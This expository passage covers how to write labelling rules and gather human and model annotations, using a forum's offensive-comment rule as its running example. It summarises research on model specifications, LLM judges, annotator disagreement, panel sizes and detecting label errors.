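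After each revision, the annotators must relabel whatever they labelled under the old rule, or the dataset will mix two standards. They should also try the new rule on fresh comments, since agreement on the old ones may only mean they remember the rulings. The owners can stop revising when the remaining disputes are careless mistakes or questions they are content to leave to the annotators. Perfect agreement is a bad target because even a useless rule such as "mark nothing" would achieve it.

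### What longer rules achieve

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe a version of this loop that they built at Cisco, in which language models do most of the labelling. Each category of harmful content has its own rule document. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long and requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, such as threats or a sustained campaign. Models from different companies apply it to real conversations. When their labels differ, an AI agent finds the passage responsible and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the correction worked and broke nothing else.

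Two of the models disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 chatbot conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, and in 0.4 when given the full document. This 57-fold reduction was the largest in the study.

People benefited less from so much detail. Three annotators using the full document on non-violent crime disagreed on 30.1% of 392 test requests, compared with 8.4% for three models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 4.3% and 3.8%. Berlin and Swanda suspect that the documents are too long for people to hold in memory, so annotators fall back on intuition. Three of the four annotators did not count a request to download a copyrighted film for free as a crime, although the document lists piracy. A forum with human annotators probably needs a shorter rule and a searchable file of past rulings.

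One disputed request was for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two of the four annotators marked it as harassment. Berlin and Swanda think the other two filed it under hate speech instead, and a clearer instruction that a request can belong to several categories would settle the disagreement. Even with the full document, three leading models still disagreed 191 times, and a check of a sample found that most of these cases were truly ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could decide between them only by assuming how much to suspect the user. The document for each category also states how cautious to be about flagging, but models given the same setting interpreted it differently, much as annotators might interpret "hostile" differently.

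Labels can also be consistently wrong. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labelling based on it missed 65% of the harassment in the test requests. Of 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Labelling based on a later version still missed 48%.

### Rules for language models

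Companies that build language models write the same kind of instructions on a larger scale. A model specification, or constitution, describes how a model should behave. An early constitution from Anthropic had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). Researchers recently counted 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Unlike the forum's rule, which only has to cover comments, these documents have to cover anything a user might ask for.

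*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) traces how a vague rule leads to inconsistent training. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model answers a request, and a copy of it criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle. The model then rewrites the answer, and developers train on the rewritten version. Later, a model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle, and those choices guide further training.

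This process doesn't fix what a principle means. Given "minimize harm", the judging model might count only physical injury in one comparison and include hurt feelings in the next. Training would then reward a blunt answer in one case and penalise a similar answer in another. If both readings come up equally often and favour opposite answers, the comparisons cancel out and the model learns nothing from the rule.

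Clear principles also cause problems when they conflict. Suppose helpfulness and politeness favour answer A, while caution favours answer B. Following the majority of the principles selects A, but putting caution first selects B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) applies the same principles through several such procedures and uses the disagreement between the results to measure how much the written principles leave undecided.

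Human annotators have to fill the same gaps. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call their freedom to do so "alignment discretion". They took two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, and in the rest they agreed or favoured neither answer. When the principles agreed, annotators still chose against them 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

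Buyl and colleagues call those choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a separate project, and the annotators were not instructed to follow them. In the dataset with the higher figure, Anthropic had largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harm. GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles is also only one of those possible. The figures are better evidence of what happens when developers collect personal opinions and later treat them as applications of a standard.

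Adding principles does not necessarily help. As Buyl and colleagues explain, a new principle may cover cases the others did not address, but it can also conflict with them. Narrowing a principle removes some conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

### Testing a specification through behaviour

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for gaps in model specs by giving models requests that set two values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write a request for each pair, plus variants in which the user leans towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one variant, a user wants a paragraph guaranteeing a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

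Twelve models answered. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, which was also one of the twelve, wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it), and Zhang and colleagues used the scale to score every answer. The disagreement score for a request x and a group of models M is

D(x, M) = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

If five models scored 6, 6, 3, 1 and 1 on one value, the standard deviation would be about 2.2, well above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. In a set of 300,000 distinct scenarios, most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000.

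Models can disagree for many reasons, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. When five very different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. In one case, giving the user information risked breaking a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

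The judges often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. In one answer, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because of the omission. The disagreement is good evidence that the specification is ambiguous, but it also makes the 9.7% figure unreliable. The figure rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer.

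In over 90% of even the most divisive scenarios, at least one answer was acceptable by majority verdict. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects the room the specification leaves for different answers. For instance, all five models passed when they refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defence, although only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

### Checking the text for contradictions

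Models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about a specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may disagree because of their training or abilities, and that outsiders do not know which version of a specification shaped a given model. Behavioural tests will also miss any contradiction that every model resolves in the same way.

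Their tool, VeriSpec, examines the text instead. They split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition P and a required behaviour Q, and grouped rules on related topics. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then searched each group for contradictions. Two rules contradict each other if

there is a situation s in which P₁ and P₂ both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂

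On the forum, "mark every comment that calls a person stupid" and "never mark a quotation" would contradict each other when someone quotes such an insult. VeriSpec reports a contradiction only if the model can describe such a situation and explain why no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolves it. It compares only rules with equal authority, since the specification already ranks the levels of authority.

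VeriSpec, which requires the model to give an argument for each contradiction it reports, reported 13, and two reviewers confirmed five of them (38.5%). Without that requirement, the same model reported 221 contradictions in the same groups of rules, of which three were real. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, and none were real.

In one confirmed case, a user asks for comments to be added to code and wants only the code back, but the code contains a syntax error. The model must either leave the error, which breaks the rule that code should run, or fix it, which breaks the rule against changing what the user did not ask to change. In another case, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out the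 false premise.

The other three cases concern a law that forbids disclosing an omission, a fictional speech in favour of slavery, and a parent who has put a child at risk and wants to hear "I'm not a bad mom". The last is probably not a contradiction, because one rule permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, so a model can follow both by not flattering the parent.

OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the findings. Four or five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, but the study cannot show how many the tool missed.

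### Borrowing from the law

He et al. adapted two legal remedies for vague statutes to AI rules, which are to agree on how to read a rule and to rewrite it. They first measured the problem by having five language models judge whether replies from 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%.

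One study tested whether five models disagreed less about how to apply a rule when they were all given the same method for interpreting it. It used the five most disputed rules, 5,000 conversations and twelve methods based on legal practice, such as keeping to a rule's narrow wording or following its broader purpose. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models received no method. The benefit depended on the rule, however, and only a few methods reduced disagreement over "humanity's benefit".

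For the rewriting test, a single model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different method each time. Another model proposed new wordings, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy, measured from 0 for unanimous judgments to 1 for an even split. It stopped when a round lowered the average by less than 0.01. A second approach used reinforcement learning and penalised large edits. The best rewrites lowered entropy from 0.345 to 0.096 for a rule about privacy and other personal rights, and from 0.337 to 0.016 for a rule on long-term risks to humanity.

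Rewriting a rule can lower its entropy and also change what it allows. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version required it not to "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Under the original wording, interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether a bread recipe complies, since it does nothing to oppose torture. The new wording settles that, but it also allows a neutral account of the slave trade, which the original might not have allowed. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, though He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended. Developers can use entropy to help find the rules that need attention, but somebody who knows a rule's purpose should approve the new wording.

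Legal systems keep records of why lawmakers adopted a rule and how courts have applied it. Constitutional AI lacks such records, according to He and colleagues. A labelling project can keep one with little effort, as a dated list of disputed items with the ruling and the reason for each.

### How much discretion to leave

Many people who write rules for models want to leave some discretion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement and accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. But it favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

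OpenAI relies more on written rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model cannot work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs people want. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", nobody outside the model could debate what it should refuse. OpenAI also expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. Anthropic has a few absolute prohibitions, while much of OpenAI's document consists of lists of considerations for unclear cases and defaults that users can override. For example, a user who asks the model to "roast" them overrides its default against abuse. The forum might want a similar exception for friends who insult each other for fun.

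Discretion is easier to defend when somebody can review it. Buyl and colleagues quote the jurist Aharon Barak's view that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". Judges publish their reasons and other courts can overrule them, whereas an annotator who picks one of two answers usually leaves no explanation. He and colleagues accept that lawmakers sometimes leave wording open on purpose so that a law can adapt, but they consider this riskier where no institution corrects bad interpretations.

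For the forum, a firm rule is worth writing when the same dispute keeps coming up and the right answer rarely depends on context, as with attacks on ideas. Sarcasm depends heavily on context, so it makes more sense to explain the rule's purpose, let annotators judge, and have them record each judgement call. If annotators repeatedly disagree about the same kind of sarcastic comment, the owners can use the recorded examples to write a rule for it.

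## Collecting labels so that disagreement is recorded

Under the forum's revised rule, annotators decide whether "Well done, genius" is offensive. An annotator may think the comment could fairly count as either an insult or a friendly joke, but the labelling form is a forced choice, so they can select only "offensive" or "not offensive". If annotators can instead select every answer they consider reasonable, the form collects a response set, which here can be "offensive", "not offensive" or both.

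### What a forced choice hides

Suppose a large group of raters (annotators who judge the quality of something) has to say whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. For 20% of them only "toxic" is reasonable, for 50% only "not toxic" is, and the remaining 30% find both reasonable. If they may click only one button, then

recorded "toxic" share = 0.20 + 0.30 × f

where f is the fraction of the torn raters who click "toxic". The recorded share is 20% if none of them do, 35% if half do and 50% if all do. Their choice may come down to which button is on the left, or to a feeling that missing a toxic reply is worse than flagging a harmless one. Yet half of all raters find "toxic" reasonable whatever f is.

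It is also impossible to infer individual raters' views from the recorded share of labels. If 35% of the labels are "toxic", the raters could be in two firm camps, or they could all find both answers reasonable and click "toxic" 35% of the time. The project must choose a standard if there are two firm camps, but may only need to provide more context if the raters are torn. Recruiting more raters would not distinguish these cases, because more forced choices would only measure the share more precisely.

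Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove this in general terms. (Luke Guerdan also led the interview study of how data scientists choose targets.) If raters can find more than one option reasonable and the form has no option for saying so, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced-choice data. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out the model behind the proof:

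O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the share of raters who hold each stable response set, the options they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. E contains the error rates, the probabilities that someone with one stable response set reports another. F contains the probabilities of clicking each button given the reported set, and O lists the recorded shares.

In the example, θ* is 0.20 for "toxic" only, 0.50 for "not toxic" only and 0.30 for both. Suppose that one in ten of the raters who would accept both labels overlooks the toxic reading, so the shares become 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27. If the raters who still accept both split evenly between the labels, the recorded "toxic" share is 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335. That figure alone doesn't show how much conviction, oversight and arbitrary choice each affected it.

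The model assumes that, for a given item, all raters have the same error rates and the same habits when choosing between two acceptable answers. Real raters probably differ in both, which makes it harder to recover response sets from forced choices, so the warning about forced choices still applies.

### Picking the wrong LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that rates another system's outputs. Developers usually check a judge by having people rate a sample, reducing their ratings to gold labels and counting how often the judge agrees with those labels. If several models are available, they keep the one that agrees most. This can go wrong when people and models resolve uncertainty differently, as in this invented case. The two judges' percentages refer to repeated runs on the same reply.

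| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Choice when torn | Recorded "toxic" share | Share accepting "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | "not toxic" | 20% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | "toxic" | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | never torn | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the company wants to block any reply that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. This reply meets that threshold according to both people's response sets and Judge A's, but Judge B would let it through. Judge B makes this mistake even though it matches people perfectly on forced choices, where Judge A looks far too harsh.

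Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect in nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They collected forced choices and response sets from each model. For each measure of agreement with people, they picked the highest-scoring model as the judge, then tested how well it filtered content and how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those picked by response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 34%, based on five models and one toxicity dataset. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the paper, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under the standard method.

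Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a model acting as a judge would also have accepted the positive option when it chose the negative one. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model.

The 31% should be treated with caution, partly because the researchers simulated the human response sets. The existing datasets held only people's forced choices, so the simulation relied on a range of assumptions about how people choose when torn between answers. The researchers also scored the judges' filtering and estimates against those response sets, which favours a selection method that uses the same information. The finding matters most to a project that cares which answers people would accept. A company that wants to predict which button users would press has less reason to prefer response sets.

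The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" button and tell raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable. A form with many options can use tick boxes instead. If a project already has forced choices, its team can collect about 100 ratings in both formats and use those to estimate how people choose when torn, according to the repository. It is unclear whether response sets take longer to collect. According to the repository's notes, they may take less effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to agonise over a single answer, and more effort when there are many options.

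### How far to trust a small panel

Response sets record one person's doubt, but differences between people show up only if several people label the same item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five people usually label each item.

Suppose that everyone who could label a comment divides 60:40 in favour of "offensive". A panel of five gives the minority answer, "not offensive", as its majority if three, four or five of its members choose it:

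P = 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

The gold label is therefore the less popular answer about 32% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. Larger panels reduce this rate slowly.

| Panel size | Minority answer wins | Panel is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 11 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 21 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 2% | almost never |

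The last column shows an equally serious problem for a project that wants to record disagreement. On a comment that divides people 60:40, more than a quarter of three-person panels would be unanimous. On a comment that divides them 90:10, a five-person panel would pick the minority answer by majority vote less than 1% of the time. Small panels therefore work well on items that few people dispute, but a project seldom knows in advance which items those are.

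### When extra annotators stop helping

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many annotators a model needs to learn from. The data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each of 3,113 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew random subsets of annotators, trained a model on the resulting vote shares, and compared its predictions for new sentence pairs with the shares among all 100 annotators.

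The comparison used KL divergence, which is lower for a closer match, and an entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is most uncertain about the items that people dispute most. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship. The total improvement is the gain from replacing majority labels with the label shares of all 100 annotators, and each percentage is the portion of that gain that a panel size achieved.

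| Annotators per item | KL divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label of all 100 | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About ten annotators are enough for matching the shares of each answer, but finding the disputed items takes 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few people can estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers, which a small panel may miss. Small panels give poor estimates of entropy even before any model is trained. The entropy of three annotators' votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten annotators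 and 0.85 for twenty.

Label smoothing is a free alternative to collecting real vote shares. It takes a hard label and moves a fixed amount of probability to the other answers. With three possible answers and a strength of 0.3, every item gets 80% for its majority answer and 10% for each of the others. If real vote shares only taught the model to be less confident, smoothing should work just as well. Kohli tried five strengths, and entropy correlations stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, no better than with hard labels, while real shares reached 0.64 in the same experiment. Smoothing adds the same amount of doubt to clear and disputed items, so the smoothed labels don't show which items are disputed. The heaviest smoothing slightly beat real shares on the most disputed third of the items, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but on the clearest third it was more than twice as far off (0.265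 against 0.121).

Smoothing the vote shares takes little effort and helps with small panels. Kohli added a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three answers, so that no answer had a share of zero. With ten annotators, this closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence. It made no reliable difference to the entropy correlation.

A project that only needs the most popular answer gains little from recording disagreement. Training on the vote shares of all 100 annotators raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.8%, which could be chance. The thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. Kohli found the same pattern in 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety, but calls that test exploratory. In that test, three raters were enough for 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Kohli also gave the smaller panels some help by always using all 100 annotators'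 votes to decide when to stop training.

### More items or more annotators

Kohli kept the number of items fixed. A real project has a limited budget, so collecting more labels per comment means labeling fewer comments. With 1,000 labels, the forum could have one annotator label each of 1,000 comments, or ten annotators label each of 100. Recent studies disagree about which is better, largely because they use the labels for different purposes.

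If the forum only wants to know how offensive its comments are on average, it should label more comments. Let σ²_c be the variance in the "offensive" share from one comment to another, and σ²_a the average variance of single votes on the same comment. With N comments, K independent votes on each and a total budget B = N × K, the variance of the estimated average is

σ²_c / N + σ²_a / (N × K) = (K × σ²_c + σ²_a) / B

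For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error of the estimated overall "offensive" share can only grow with K, the number of votes per comment. Suppose half of the comments have an "offensive" share of 20% and the other half 80%. The variance between comments, σ²_c, is then 0.09, and the variance among votes on the same comment, σ²_a, is 0.16. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for one vote per comment and 3.3 points for ten.

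One label per item can also be enough for adjusting a model's confidence. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, so errors in individual labels tend to average out over the dataset. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), temperature scaling with one annotation per example matched calibration with the full vote shares on every benchmark, though a more flexible method that used the full shares was the best overall.

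The number of ratings needed to compare two models depends on how the project scores them. Pandita and colleagues took three datasets with many ratings and simulated two models, one that answered just like the human raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers replaced at random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably reveal the difference. The table compares two ways of scoring, accuracy against the majority label and the average gap between the model's vote shares and the human raters'.

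| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Per item | Ratings needed for vote shares | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 5,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stanford toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 |

Comparing vote shares took fewer ratings in total but many per item. For accuracy, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100. Pandita and colleagues summarise two earlier studies from 2026 that gave stronger support for using extra raters. One covered seven datasets. The other covered five and found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough with more than ten per item.

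These results may not apply to real models, because 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten items. The simulated model was worse by the same amount on every item, so any ten items would show the difference. A real model might fail only on sarcasm, and ten comments could easily include no sarcastic ones.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) suggests using smaller panels. It presents a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator, which can be used even when each person has labelled only a few items. In simulations, panels of three made the best use of the annotations and larger panels added little, but projects with few annotations per item needed more items.

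The value of each additional label also falls quickly. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tried to predict one annotator's emotion label for a turn of dialogue from the labels of the other two annotators. In one of the three dialogue collections they used, the first label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats and the second by a further 0.221. In the other two collections as well, the second label reduced the error by less than half as much as the first.

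It would therefore make sense to give every comment a few labels and use the rest where they are likely to help most. Wen and colleagues tested uneven allocation on a related problem, predicting the labels for the next turn of a dialogue. It beat equal allocation in two of the three collections, but not in the third, where the value of an extra vote was hard to predict. The forum's owners could reasonably start with three labels per comment and add more when those three disagree. But three annotators will all agree 28% of the time on a comment that divides opinion 60:40, so the owners should also send a random sample of unanimous comments to a larger panel.

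### Whom to ask

A 60:40 split describes a particular group of people. Suppose a comment attacks a minority that makes up 10% of the forum's users. Of that minority, 90% find the comment offensive, as do 30% of everyone else. Among all users the share is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 36%

A panel split evenly between the minority and other users would give 60%, so the majority label depends on whom the forum recruits. If the forum picks five users at random, there is a 59% chance that none belongs to the minority.

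If the forum wants to describe its users' opinions, it should recruit enough people from each group to estimate each group's opinions separately, then weight the groups by size. It can still decide to give more weight to the people under attack, but that decision is then on record. A forum applying a written policy needs people who know the policy. Their backgrounds matter less, though background can still affect how someone reads an unclear comment.

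Language models are a cheap addition to the panel, and they can give a probability for each answer. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three models label news sentences and online comments, among other texts. In all six comparisons, the full probabilities matched people's vote shares more closely than the top answer alone did. But when the researchers used the models' output in a statistical analysis without human labels to correct it, the probabilities gave better results in only five of nine cases. With a small human sample for correction, they gave better results in all nine. These results support using models to supplement a limited number of human labels, but not to replace the human panel.

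### What to record with each label

Every label should carry an identifier for the person who gave it, and that identifier should stay the same across items. Without it, nobody can tell whether four votes for "not offensive" came from people who rarely mark anything as offensive. Identifiers also prevent overconfidence about results. In the Stanford toxicity data, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When Pandita and colleagues ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell two models apart by accuracy, but the figure rose to 2,500 when they took the batches into account.

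The weighting described above requires information about the annotators' backgrounds. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, provides a useful checklist that covers age, gender, nationality, country of residence, education and political orientation, as well as pay, the number of annotators per item and how the project resolved disagreements. The audit credits papers for reporting personal details only if they give actual numbers. A forum needs only the personal details that could plausibly affect its labels. Because such details can identify people, the forum should ask for broad bands, such as an age range, and store them apart from the labels.

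Confidence deserves its own question because a response set doesn't capture it. An annotator can be certain that both answers are reasonable, or can believe that only one is right and be unsure which. People also use confidence scales differently, so a rating of "70% sure" is more informative when annotator identifiers make it possible to compare it with the same person's other answers.

The form should also save when the annotator opened the item and when they answered, which helps in finding rushed work. Wen and colleagues had to simulate the order in which votes arrived because their datasets did not fully record it. Each label also needs the version number of the instructions, so that the owners can find the labels to redo after a rule changes.

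## Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

Four of the forum's five annotators mark a comment as offensive, and the fifth marks it as "not offensive". The vote is four to one whether the fifth clicked the wrong button or had a sound reason for finding the comment harmless.

Which explanation is likelier depends on the other comments in the batch. Suppose that some comments are clearly offensive, and that annotators mislabel these by accident 5% of the time. The rest are contentious, and each annotator has a 20% chance of sincerely choosing "not offensive". The chance of a four-to-one vote is then

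clear comment: 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 20%

contentious comment: 5 × 0.20 × 0.80⁴ = 41%

Accidents cause 82% of the four-to-one votes if one comment in ten is contentious, but only 33% if half are. A project team seldom knows what proportion of comments is contentious, so it needs evidence other than the votes to tell accidents from legitimate disagreement.

### What agreement scores leave out

Many projects report Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators. It has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, but the chance agreement comes from how often each of the two uses each label. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 comments:

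| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A: not offensive | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments. If they had labelled at random while keeping their own totals, they would have agreed on half:

chance agreement = 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

B may have hurried and missed 15 insults, or may believe that insults between friends are harmless. Kappa is 0.60 in both cases, because the calculation uses only the four counts.

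Kappa can also be low when raters rarely disagree. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the pairs and gave the same verdict on 90.4%. Chance agreement was 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a score of 0.894. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, "chance" in these formulas is an assumption about how people would label if nothing made them agree. Switching from kappa to AC1 changes that assumption, so a project should report the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside either coefficient.

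High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four language-model systems that searched company filings for debt terms. If all four overlook the same clause, their outputs are the same as for a filing without it. When all four had marked a filing negative, a Dawid–Skene model, which estimates true labels from the outputs alone, put the chance that the filing contained the term at less than 0.01%.

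### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators' own explanations are better evidence. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected annotators' reasons as they labelled, so nobody had to guess them afterwards. In about 13% of its data, people gave the same label for different reasons, so people who agree on a label can still read the item differently.

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second round in which annotators judged the reasons given for each label. In the first round, four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.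 At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements in all.

In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The second says that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason in round one | Its author in round two | The other three |
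|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A piece of newspaper costs five dollars | Rejects it | All reject it |
| Neutral | The text says only how low the price may be | Accepts it | All accept it |
| Neutral | The text gives no maximum price | Accepts it | All accept it |
| Contradiction | The text says cents, not $5 | Rejects it | Two accept it, one rejects it |

Entailment and contradiction each received one vote in the first round, which gives no reason to treat them differently. After the second round, nobody defended entailment, but two people still found contradiction reasonable, even though the annotator who chose it had given it up.

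Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it stand by their reason for it. Annotators did not stand by 221 of their 1,933 reasons, and the rule removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%). Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that can handle several labels per item, then rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Items still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained. Error rates in ordinary datasets are probably lower, because these items came from a collection of items that people had already disagreed about.

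The rule depends on how willing people are to admit mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed the data and found that the chance of withdrawing a label varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the usual odds of withdrawing a label. That figure is rough because there were only four annotators, but it suggests a self-critical person will seem to make more errors than a stubborn one.

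The reanalysis also found that certain pairs of annotators were consistently more likely to accept each other's reasons. These pairs may share an interpretation, but they may also share a shortcut or have learned from the same examples. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found steady habits in the explanations. A classifier could identify the writer from one explanation 57% of the time, and from the average of 50 explanations 96% of the time. This consistency makes random clicking unlikely, but it doesn't show that an annotator's reading is correct.

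### Can software find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures the quality of the whole ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5, reading the reasons | 21 | 17.6% |
| Datamaps, using labels only | 24 | 22.8% |
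| Fewest votes among 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5% |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 42 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46 | 31.3% |
| Fewest approvals from the other three annotators | 47 | 46.5% |

Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigned low probability throughout training. It did only slightly better than chance at finding mistakes. Three people who had read the reasons given for the labels found mistakes more accurately than the votes of a hundred people who had not, although sharing a background with the authors may have helped them. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did almost as well as the three people among the 100 labels ranked most suspect, but it ranked the remaining labels less well.

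Of the 100 labels that each GPT model or human method ranked most likely to be wrong, at most 11 were correct labels on items with a single valid answer. Nearly all the other false alarms were defensible labels on items with several valid answers, so these methods tended to flag unusual readings as errors. The best ranking came from a simple combination that sorted labels by the four annotators' votes and used Datamaps to break ties, with an average precision of 50.4%.

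### Language models as annotators

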